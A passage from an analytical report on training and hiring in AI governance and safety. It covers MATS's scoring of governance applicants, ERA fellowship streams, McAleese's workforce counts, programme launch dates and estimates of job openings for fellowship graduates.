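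The set has several contradictions. The number of people who reached the third stage is about 600 in one description, 804 in the table and 1,059 in MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. The introduction to the governance analysis gives about 250 applicants for Technical Governance, but its calculations use 373. According to the commentary on the funnel, Theory and Compute Infrastructure applicants passed most stages at higher rates than Empirical applicants. In the table, however, Compute Infrastructure applicants had lower pass rates at every stage, and Theory applicants had a higher rate only at the stage where mentors decided whom to rank.

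The numbers of applicants and offers are more reliable than the commentary or the third-stage figures, because the different analyses agree on them and they fit what MATS has published elsewhere. MATS planned for 120 fellows, according to its *Summer 2026*, which also confirms that applicants can choose as many tracks as they like. By May, 108 people had accepted offers, and another 63 on the waiting list could have filled the remaining places before the programme began in June. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* includes a copy of MATS's page from March 2026, which lists the same five tracks.

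### How MATS scored governance applicants

Language models graded applications in the second stage. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution covered machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. MATS also reduced the research grade if an applicant's experience was not directly relevant, multiplying it by 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. A lawyer with top grades for research and soft skills but zero for technical execution could score at most 65% of the maximum, or 45% if the lawyer's research was in a distant field.

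For governance applicants, MATS graded analytical communication instead of technical execution, and adjusted the research grade to reflect relevance to policy as well as to technical work. A lawyer could then get credit for explaining a regulation clearly, and an engineer for knowing how the technology worked.

The analysis used AUC to test whether the scores predicted mentors' choices. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

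| Group | People | Ranked | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58–0.81 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Empirical, all applicants | 1,683 | 147 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Empirical, third stage only | 791 | 147 | 0.68 | 0.63–0.72 |

The governance scores were clearly better than chance, but the reported figures probably overstate how good they were. In the Empirical track, MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, so mentors could not rank the low scorers they never saw. Among applicants who did reach the mentors, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.68. The governance figures have the same problem because they also include people who did not reach the third stage. MATS does not give a third-stage figure for governance.

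A ranking from any stream, including a technical one, counted as a success. If an interpretability mentor ranked someone who had applied to both Technical Governance and Empirical, that made the governance score look more accurate without showing that a governance mentor agreed with it. Only 39 people were ranked across the two governance tracks, so a few such cases could change the result.

The research grade was the most useful part of the score, with an AUC of 0.79 on its own, compared with 0.66 for analytical communication and 0.61 for soft skills. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research grades. A writing test that 82 applicants completed had an AUC of 0.53, close to chance. Writing is central to policy work, so the test may have measured writing poorly, but the sample was too small to tell. MATS suggested keeping the test until the autumn cohort provided more data.

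Even a score that perfectly predicts mentors' choices may not identify the best researchers. In three MATS cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work, perhaps because nearly everyone admitted was good enough at coding that the differences didn't matter. When MATS produced the analysis, nobody had yet rated the summer 2026 fellows' work, so it could not run the same check on the governance scores.

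MATS has changed its application process again for winter 2027. Empirical applicants who pass the first stage must take one or two standard assessments before they can apply to streams. According to MATS, applicants to every other track go straight to choosing streams. This leaves more of the judgement about governance candidates to the mentors.

### What became of the Technical Governance track

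The separate Technical Governance track lasted only until the next cohort. For autumn 2026, MATS introduced a list of seven tracks, which it kept for winter 2027: Empirical, Theory, Policy and Governance, Strategy and Forecasting, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building.

Technical governance now falls mainly under two MATS tracks. According to MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, Policy and Governance includes "the technical systems that make governance enforceable." MATS's *Systems Security* covers ways to verify how people use AI chips, along with the technology needed to enforce export controls. Baker's stream, which he now leads with Anjay Friedman, appears in both tracks.

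MATS does not give a reason for the change on its track pages, but the overlap among applicants is a plausible one. Of the 373 people who chose Technical Governance in summer 2026, 234, or nearly two-thirds, also chose Policy and Strategy.

The new tracks have different requirements. Systems Security requires expertise in a subject such as cryptography, chip security or operating systems. MATS's *Policy and Governance* calls for rigorous reasoning and clear writing rather than a particular technical specialty. Someone who knows a little about both chips and treaties can apply to both tracks, but MATS no longer has a track designed mainly for that combination.

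Policy and Governance has 12 streams for winter 2027, about a third as many as Empirical. The autumn streams show how broad the subject has become. One mentor wanted to design a government insurance scheme for AI disasters that would not simply subsidise AI companies. Others offered projects on how AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, how China and the West could coordinate on safety, and how Congress could oversee an executive branch that uses AI to work much faster. Fellows are supposed to produce work that officials, companies or other researchers can use, such as a policy memo, a comment on a proposed regulation or a technical specification.

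MATS teaches evaluation mostly in its Empirical track, where the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both lead streams. Evaluation was part of MATS before the programme had a governance track. In summer 2024, MATS scholar Jai Dhyani contributed to RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on research-engineering tasks. Counting only the governance tracks would therefore miss much of MATS's training in dangerous-capability evaluation.

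MATS offers every fellow in the winter 2027 cohort, governance or technical, $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). The compute budget is up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 on technical ones.

### What alumni do next

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The later figure includes more recent alumni, who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that results have worsened.

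In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey, 46% of those eligible. MATS found that 49% of them were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. In a 2025 survey, at least 83% of respondents from each cohort analysed said they worked at an AI safety organisation, but some cohorts had as few as four respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

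Alumni most often credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30) and giving them professional connections (24). These benefits could also help someone in governance, although a policy employer may care less about a machine-learning paper.

MATS does not report any of these outcome figures separately for governance fellows. A fellow who studied AI treaties and then joined a company's technical safety team would count as a success, even though the governance workforce had not grown.

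## How large and how fast the shift was

How far training has moved towards governance depends on whether one counts applications, places or jobs. Of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 27% chose a governance track, but at most 15% of the offers went to governance applicants who had not also chosen empirical research. Applications show what newcomers are curious about, while places depend more on money and mentors. Jobs come closest to measuring how much governance work gets done, but they lag behind training, and many people in them never took a course or fellowship.

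Evaluation jobs are hard to classify as either technical or governance work. Someone who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack spends the day writing code, so the job is technical if classified by skill, but it is governance if classified by purpose, because the results help a government or company decide what to do about the model. Moving three evaluation bodies from one category to the other is enough to change which is larger.

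### A count of the people in jobs

Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the whole AI safety field in 2022 and again in September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to the work of one full-time employee.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | About 300 | About 600 | Twofold |
| Non-technical FTEs | About 100 | About 500 | Fivefold |
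| Non-technical share | 25% | 45% | |

McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers himself. His non-technical category covers more than governance. Of the 489 full-time-equivalent staff in the detailed table, 223 are at organisations he labels as governance, and most of the rest are in research or advocacy. Pause AI, a campaign group, accounts for 20.

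The two totals imply that non-technical staff grew by about 71% a year and technical staff by 26%. McAleese's curves, fitted to the years since 2010, give lower rates of about 30% and 21%. He assumed that each organisation had as many staff when it was founded as it had in 2025, so the curves miss any growth in between. They still show non-technical staff growing faster, and he saw that growth accelerate around 2023, although a straight line fitted the whole period well.

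His tables also give each organisation's founding year, which allows another test. If the field turned towards governance after ChatGPT, organisations founded since then should employ a larger share of non-technical people than older ones. The figures below come from adding up his entries, excluding organisations that have closed.

| Founded | Evaluation FTEs | Other technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical share | Share with evaluation added |
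|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 0 | 361 | 294 | 45% | 45% |
| Since 2023 | 100 | 143 | 195 | 45% | 67% |
| All | 100 | 504 | 489 | 45% | 54% |

The new organisations are no less technical than the old ones, so for the non-technical share to have risen from 25%, the older non-technical organisations must have nearly tripled their staff in three years while the older technical ones grew by only a fifth. Some older non-technical organisations did grow quickly, including GovAI, which tripled its spending between 2023 and 2025. But the 2022 estimate probably also missed people. Three research organisations that already existed in 2022, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, have 55 FTEs between them in the 2025 table, more than half of the 2022 non-technical total. The fivefold growth is therefore probably an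 overestimate.

The last column looks quite different because of METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, the only three organisations McAleese classes as evaluators. He dates all three to 2023, although METR's team had started earlier inside another nonprofit. Together they account for 100 of the 604 technical FTEs, about one in six. Grouping them with governance raises its share of the new organisations to two-thirds. The figure of 100 is rough because some of the British institute's 50 technical staff worked on other kinds of safety research, and the institute's own count is higher.

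### Missing people and inflated entries

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that the analysis really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. The researcher said that many academics do safety research without using that label, and that the list left out Chinese groups that do use it. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at 18 full-time equivalents, compared with 10 in the table. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and said he might add a category for everyone else.

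Someone at the Leverhulme Centre made the opposite complaint, that the table's figure of 25 FTEs for the centre was too high. They said the centre covers AI ethics and the humanities broadly, and perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. They expected similar problems with other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and saw no reason to include the governance staff of some AI companies but not others. McAleese replied that he could lower the centre's figure and add more companies. The non-technical table still has entries for OpenAI and DeepMind but none for Anthropic.

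Other readers asked what made an organisation eligible and named missing policy groups, such as Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese said he had looked for organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to that work, and had not come across those groups. This rule is loose enough that another person applying it could produce quite a different list.

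The effect of some of these errors is easy to test. Cutting the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute to a quarter of their listed size lowers the non-technical share only from 45% to 43%. Errors in the AI companies' headcounts matter more. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the closest thing to a new count for 2026, gives a rough estimate of about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of the workforce. About 200 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 25. The two may well define safety work differently, but if the additional 175 people were all technical, the non-technical share of McAleese's count would fall to 39%. Cutting the two institutes as well would lower it to 37%.

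That is still well above 25%. But nobody has corrected the 2022 figure in the same way, and the change looks so large because of that figure.

McAleese also mentions that the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so part of the increase may come from people relabeling work they already did.

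### ERA's fellows by stream

Staff counts include many people who learned their work elsewhere. The ERA Fellowship in Cambridge gives a more direct view of training because it publishes its fellows' names and divides them into streams. It has run every summer since 2021 and began as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a programme on existential risks of all kinds.

The table counts each fellow once, in the stream where ERA listed them, regardless of their project's title. ERA did not yet use its present streams in 2022, so the figures for that year follow the headings Aldred (2022) used to group the fellows' final talks in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*. The later figures come from ERA's *Our Fellows* (summer 2024), its summer 2025 list, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

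| Cohort | Technical safety | Technical governance | AI governance | AI governance as a share of AI fellows | Share with technical governance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 3 | — | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Summer 2024 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 32% | 71% |
| Summer 2025 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 40% | 70% |
| Winter 2026 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 27% | 65% |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 38% | 71% |

Fifteen more fellows in 2022 worked on other subjects, mostly biological, nuclear and climate risks. One of them studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems, so the AI total for that year could be counted as seven.

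When technical governance is counted as governance, the governance share of the AI places rose from half to about 70% by 2024 and then stayed there, but the share fell when technical governance is counted as technical work. The cohorts are so small that one fellow can change a percentage by about four points, but that is too little to explain the gap between the two definitions.

A stricter rule would sort fellows by what they studied, but nobody could apply it to every cohort because the winter 2026 list gives biographies without project titles. ERA's loose labels can make technical governance look too big or too small. For example, ERA's *About the Fellowship* places evaluations in the technical stream, but in summer 2026 a technical governance fellow built an evaluation for goals hidden in a model's instructions. Another technical governance fellow wrote recommendations on British labour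 policy. In 2024, a project on self-destruct mechanisms for AI chips came under ordinary governance.

ERA's biggest change was to stop covering risks other than AI. In January 2023 its main funder paid for a student programme on existential risks in general (Good Ventures, *Existential Risk Alliance*, 2023). The next grant was for a fellowship on the risks of advanced AI (Good Ventures, *Existential Risk Alliance*, 2024). ERA therefore had a plan for an AI-only summer by January 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT came out. The number of AI fellows rose from 6 in 2022 to 28 in 2024. Technical safety also gained five places, so the new governance places were ones that would otherwise have gone to people studying pandemics, nuclear war or the climate.

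The 2023 cohort falls between the two. According to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023), staff chose 31 fellows from 631 applications and decided how many to take in each subject by comparing the quality of the applications. The retrospective does not list how many fellows were in each subject. AI governance received 167 applications and technical AI safety received 127, so governance was already the more popular AI subject before ERA had a technical governance stream.

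The shares since 2024 are weak evidence of demand, because ERA decides how large each stream is. They also exclude the separate programmes ERA now runs on biosecurity and on the security of advanced AI. The security programme supports projects on using hardware to verify what data centres do. Including those participants would probably raise the share of technical governance.

### Launch dates

The start dates of the programmes described in earlier sections span more than four years. The months in this table count from November 2022 and are approximate where the start date is a season.

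| Start | Programme | Kind | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | BlueDot's separate governance track | Open course | −10 |
| By summer 2022 | GovAI's three-month fellowship | Research fellowship | Before |
| 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship, later Horizon | Placement fellowship | Before |
| 2022 | EU Tech Policy Fellowship, later Talos | Training and placement | Before |
| Early 2023 | GovAI's policy programme pilot | Part-time course | 3 |
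| Summer 2023 | BlueDot's redesigned governance course | Open course | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | ERA's technical governance stream | Research fellowship | 19 |
| Summer 2024 | MATS's first group of governance mentors | Research programme | 19 |
| August–September 2024 | TechCongress' AI Safety Fellowship | Placement fellowship | 21–22 |
| September 2024 | ARENA's week on evaluation | Bootcamp | 22 |
| January 2025 | BlueDot's five-day governance course | Short open course | 26 |
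| October 2025 | GovAI's Washington fellowship | Research fellowship | 35 |
| February 2026 | The Valencian evaluation diploma | University programme | 39 |
| Summer 2026 | MATS's Technical Governance track | Research programme | 43 |
| Summer 2026 | MIRI's technical governance fellowship | Research fellowship | 43 |

Open courses, research fellowships and placement fellowships all existed before ChatGPT. In the first year after its release, organisations that already taught governance accounted for most of the growth by expanding their programmes. GovAI, for instance, doubled its number of fellows in 2023, an increase that would not appear in a list of launches. Technical and more general programmes took longer to change. ERA and MATS took about a year and a half to make governance a larger part of their programmes.

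Formal teaching of evaluation also lagged behind hiring. The British taskforce was hiring experienced researchers by summer 2023. ARENA ran its first week on evaluation more than a year later, four months after the release of Inspect.

Launch dates make some organisations look slower than they were. MATS spent more than a year looking for governance mentors, so its 19 months include time spent recruiting as well as deciding. The table also covers only the main programmes. A full list might include an earlier evaluation course or a technical governance project that never had its own track.

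### What holds under every measure

The number of people working in AI governance grew by every measure. Organisations founded since 2023 have 195 non-technical FTEs, nearly twice McAleese's estimate for the entire field in 2022. Even if the field actually had 200 that year, its non-technical workforce has more than doubled. ERA had three governance fellows in 2022 and between seven and twelve in each later cohort, excluding technical governance. GovAI had at least six times as many fellows in 2025 as in 2022.

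Technical work also gained people, so the change was not a move out of technical research. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he found 604. ERA more than doubled its technical places, and MATS expanded while remaining mostly technical.

Governance may also have taken a larger share, but this is less certain. McAleese's comparison of 2022 with 2025 shows an increase, but his 2022 figure is doubtful, and the organisations founded since then have the same balance as the older ones. At ERA, the answer depends entirely on whether technical governance counts as governance. The evidence is much stronger for an increase in the combined share of governance, technical governance and evaluation, which rose at ERA and is far higher among new organisations than among old ones.

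Training in evaluation and technical governance went from almost nothing to several programmes within about four years of ChatGPT's release. Ordinary governance training was already under way, and it grew at very different rates between programmes. ERA changed its balance in one step by summer 2024 and has kept it roughly the same since, whereas GovAI more than doubled its intake between 2024 and 2025.

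## Are there enough jobs for the people trained?

When Peter Wildeford asked in May 2023 what people would do after their fellowships, GovAI was taking 24 fellows a year. By 2026, several hundred people a year were finishing governance fellowships and entering a field in which McAleese had counted about 500 non-technical jobs in 2025.

### What anyone knows about employers' needs

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws together about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guessed that the number finishing each year is "in the mid-hundreds". By comparison, 2,000 to 2,500 people are due to finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

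Zurek found "close to zero" public information about what governance employers currently need. The most thorough account was still Clarke's 2023 interviews. Some newer, unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and people who understand both policy and the technology, but Zurek was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. Zurek had also been involved in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS. The estimated number of graduates could easily be wrong by a couple of hundred, though nobody seems to have published a better estimate.

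At least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite receiving plenty of applications. Zurek thought they might have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. Poor selection could also explain the unfilled places, since even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and staff with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Zurek suggested that programmes pass on the details of people they nearly accepted, so that those applicants could go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. Under either explanation, unfilled places don't show that there are jobs for people who complete the fellowships.

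### Openings and graduates

A rough calculation shows how tight the market might be. A job opens to newcomers when an employer creates a post or when someone leaves the field. (When someone moves from one governance organisation to another, the old post opens but the new one closes.) The number of openings in a year is therefore

openings = existing posts × (growth rate + departure rate)

McAleese's two totals imply that non-technical staff grew by 71% a year, but the 2022 total was probably too low, so this estimate assumes 30%. It also assumes that 10% of staff leave the field each year, because nobody has measured departures. With 500 posts, employers would have 150 new posts and 50 vacancies to fill. If "mid-hundreds" means 500 graduates, there would be 2.5 graduates for each of these 200 openings.

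| Assumptions | Openings a year | Graduates competing | Graduates per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Growth of 10% instead of 30% | 100 | 500 | 5.0 |
| Growth of 71%, as McAleese's two totals imply | 405 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Departures of 20% instead of 10% | 250 | 500 | 2.0 |
| Half of openings go to people who never did a fellowship | 100 | 500 | 5.0 |
| Only 300 graduates want these jobs | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
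| 1,000 posts instead of 500 | 400 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 posts and 300 graduates | 400 | 300 | 0.8 |

None of the single changes in the table produces enough jobs. With everything else as in the base case, there would be enough only if the field had 1,250 posts or if only 200 graduates were looking for work in it. But the two changes combined in the last row are enough, and both are plausible, because McAleese's count leaves out most government departments, legislatures and companies, and because some fellows are officials who go back to their old jobs, while others start a PhD or move into technical work.

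Competition for jobs could also increase over time. In the base case, 300 graduates fail to find a post in the first year. A year later, the field has 650 posts and 260 openings. If all 300 are still looking and another 500 people graduate, 800 people are competing, or 3.1 per opening. The ratio stays at 2.5 only if half of the 300 stop looking. These figures exclude the thousands of people who have taken an open course but never had a fellowship.

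Job advertisements offer a partial check. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses AI safety and security jobs advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board had labelled 890 of them as needing policy skills, or about 300 a year. Leadership roles, such as director or head of a team, made up 118 of the 890, which leaves about 260 jobs a year for people below that level. This is reasonably close to 200, but the two figures measure different things. The board includes jobs filled by people from similar organisations and misses jobs that employers fill without advertising.

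The same formula gives a much worse result for technical research. With about 600 posts, 21% growth and 10% departures, there would be fewer than 190 openings for at least 2,000 graduates. Many of those graduates presumably find work in universities and technology companies that McAleese did not count. Governance graduates can also work elsewhere, so the calculation is a better guide to competition for jobs at specialist AI safety organisations than to graduates' risk of unemployment.

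### Where 647 fellows went

Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine "late-stage" programmes, meaning ones that could lead directly to a job.

| Fellowship | People in the dataset | Took another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
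| Talos | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 0% |
| All | 647 | 11.1% |

Clay found it surprising that 72 people, or 11.1%, had taken another fellowship afterwards, since none of these programmes is meant to be much more senior than the others. This could be a sign that people can't find jobs, but some may simply need more time to change careers. A commenter suggested thinking of a fellowship as paid time to make that change, which might take three months for one person and six for another. ERA's high figure fits this second explanation, because Clay thought ERA might be an earlier step for people who later join other programmes. The dataset has 13 links between ERA and GovAI, as many as between any other pair of programmes.

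The true share is probably higher than 11.1%. Some people in the dataset were still in their fellowships and had not had time to start another. Clay also expected people to leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles.

Clay's other main finding, that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, is much weaker. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted, and told a reader who asked that there had been no formal definition of working in AI safety. The dataset covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left for unrelated careers would have less reason to mention it. Clay called the result directional rather than conclusive.

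Clay was somewhat reassured that the figure matched MATS's own report of 80%. But MATS supplied a third of the people in the dataset, so the two figures are not independent. The 80% also combines technical and governance fellows. If 80% of 500 governance graduates found lasting posts in the field every year, they would fill 400 jobs, twice the number of openings in the base case. Either the field is much larger than McAleese's count, or many of the people counted in the 80% are in short-term posts, technical jobs or further fellowships. GovAI's figure of about 60% after a year is a better guide because it counts only longer-term governance roles, although few other programmes are as selective.

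### What employers advertise

The number of AI jobs on the 80,000 Hours board rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Most of the growth came during 2023, and the number then levelled off until a record month in January 2025. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high. 80,000 Hours also moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings at that time, so its staff may have been looking harder for such jobs. They had also become better at finding jobs of all kinds.

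Most of the advertised jobs were for people with one to nine years of experience. Fewer were for people with no experience or for senior people, although employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience. Jobs for senior people may not appear on a public board.

A later and much smaller sample looks worse for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), an unsigned analysis, covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title such as director or chief of staff. The analysis counted a job as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if it asked for no more than two years of experience. Most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority,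 so some of those jobs may have been suitable for recent graduates.

Entry-level jobs are also scarce outside AI governance. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), only 4.5% of advertisements for software developers in early 2026 were for entry-level jobs, and the occupations in which employers mostly seek senior staff are largely white-collar. Governance organisations may therefore be following the wider market rather than being unusually unwilling to train people.

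Public-sector hiring also depends heavily on one employer. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs in Zurek's analysis of job-board data, including 84 of the 212 that needed policy skills. All other public institutions together advertised 128 such jobs in three years, or about 43 a year. Nonprofits advertised 131 and the leading AI companies 90.

Nearly half of the policy jobs (414 of 890) also required research skills, which helps people leaving research fellowships. Lawyers had fewer options. Only 44 jobs in the dataset were labelled as legal, and 25 of those also required research skills.

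### Congress

Congress could employ many more of these people than it does. In October 2026 Irwin reported that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, was hiring an AI fellow for the next Congress. The fellow would apparently be the only person a House member employed directly to work solely on AI. Moran said that in other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff. The majority party largely chooses these staff, so experts can lose their jobs when control of the House changes.

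If a quarter of the House's 435 members followed Moran's example, they would create about 109 posts, more than half of a year's openings in the base case. Irwin wrote that others were expected to follow, but one vacancy is not much to base a career plan on.

The demand seems real. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described congressional aides coming to him because their boss wanted to "do something on AI" but gave no further direction. Hammond saw a shortage of technical talent, especially on the right. His think tank runs an AI policy fellowship for conservatives who already work in Congress or the administration, so they don't need new jobs afterwards.

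Congress lacks money set aside for the posts. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. Reviving the office would cost close to $100 million a year, by one estimate in Transformer. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that members introduced a bill to do so in November 2026, but earlier attempts had failed. A smaller replacement inside Congress's audit office has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Congress can fund its own experts at whatever level it likes. But voters tend to believe it already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Until they do, offices will keep relying on placement fellowships, whose posts are temporary.

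### The federal forecast and the dismissals

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) estimated how many AI workers the federal government would need to hire in 2028.

| Scenario | Growth in the federal AI workforce over five years | Hires needed in 2028 | Of whom recent graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 17.6% | 730–1,100 | 400–600 |
| Accelerated | 100% | 2,300–3,400 | 1,200–1,900 |

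These numbers are much larger than the 200 openings in the base case, but most of the jobs would not be in governance. NSF counted anyone who uses AI or machine-learning skills at work, and put the existing workforce at 10,000 or more. It did list policy, governance, oversight and safety among the areas likely to need more people. About half of the openings for AI-focused jobs were for new master's graduates, and a fifth were for new PhDs.

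By October 2024 the White House reported that the government had hired 250 AI practitioners under President Biden's AI Talent Surge, and officials planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Then the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. Many of the new employees were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation, as Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* points out. Most of the experts had gone by April 2025, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). The Independent reported that one recruiter, who had helped hire about 250 of them, thought only about 10% remained, or around 25 people.

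The same administration later started hiring technologists again through a programme called Tech Force. FedScoop reported that in May 2026 it had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work. By November it had 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is still twice the roughly 250 people the Talent Surge hired in its first year, a comparison LawAI's *US Tech Force* drew when the programme was new. The government also wants at least 33% of its outside hires to be early in their careers, according to Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

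The forecast is for 2028, so its total may still prove accurate. But it didn't help people who joined an agency in 2024 to work on AI safety and lost their jobs a few months later. The government needed expertise as much as before, but its leadership had changed. The recovery has also favoured engineers, and graduates of governance fellowships who can't write software have gained little from it.

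### Too many juniors or too few seniors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations short of supervisors hire only people who need little supervision, and they rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would do too much damage. Some large organisations had people available to supervise but could not get permission to add posts.

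Teichman's interviewees said the main gap among candidates for governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People can learn some of this by reading, but not how to build relationships across parties or judge when a proposal has a chance. Only a few of the interviews concerned governance, but the hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact wanted much the same. Their ideal policy lead had worked directly with government, had a strong network there, and had a record of turning technical research into clear memos.

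Neither set of interviews shows how severe the shortage is. Almost any employer would like more experienced applicants, and might say so in an interview even if the shortage were mild. If organisations were desperate for senior people, they would probably be raising pay, leaving posts open for months or training promising juniors to fill them. Teichman and BlueDot reported nothing systematic about pay or how long vacancies lasted.

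Senior applicants can also find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. If employers were so short of experienced people, the move should have been easier for them. Zurek offers a likely explanation in a discussion of senior operations jobs. Organisations want people who are both experienced and committed to the cause, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people who don't share their concerns. Employers are partly responsible for the shortage, since they could relax the requirement for commitment.

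A field can have too many junior candidates and too few senior researchers at the same time, partly because the shortage of senior researchers limits the number of junior jobs. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, an organisation that fails to fill one senior post also has three fewer junior jobs to offer. More fellowships for recent graduates would increase competition for those jobs without adding supervisors. A programme that helps mid-career officials move into the field would do more, because they might later supervise juniors.

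The evidence for a surplus of junior candidates is stronger than the evidence for a severe shortage of senior ones, because it includes counts of people and job postings as well as opinions. Junior candidates probably have the best prospects if they have experience or skills that employers say are scarce, such as a year in a government office or enough technical skill to check a company's claims.

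### Citizenship, location and corporate work

Governance jobs are also split among several small markets. People who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others require a law or policy degree, as Zurek notes. Technical researchers can move between countries more easily, because a result about how a model behaves is as useful in London as in California.

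These limits can leave posts empty in one place while graduates look for work in another. NSF expected too few citizens and permanent residents with master's degrees and doctorates to enter federal service, even though American universities also train many foreign students. Graduates from outside the United States and Europe have the fewest options. A reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are there, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. If the base case of 2.5 graduates per opening is roughly right for the whole field, it is far too optimistic for graduates from outside those two places.

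Companies offer many more jobs. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, analysed more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. They found that employers were seeking more than 100,000 people a year with skills in AI ethics or governance. The share of advertisements asking for these skills was growing and was highest in finance and information.

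That is 500 times the number of openings in the base case, but few of the jobs resemble the ones that fellowships prepare people for. An advertisement can mention AI governance as one skill among many, and Wiese and colleagues found that employers wanted it combined with technical, managerial and regulatory skills. At a bank, the work might be documenting how a lending model makes decisions and checking that it complies with the law. Someone who spent three months studying treaties on AI would still have to learn most of this, while a lawyer or auditor who took a short governance course might be a good candidate.

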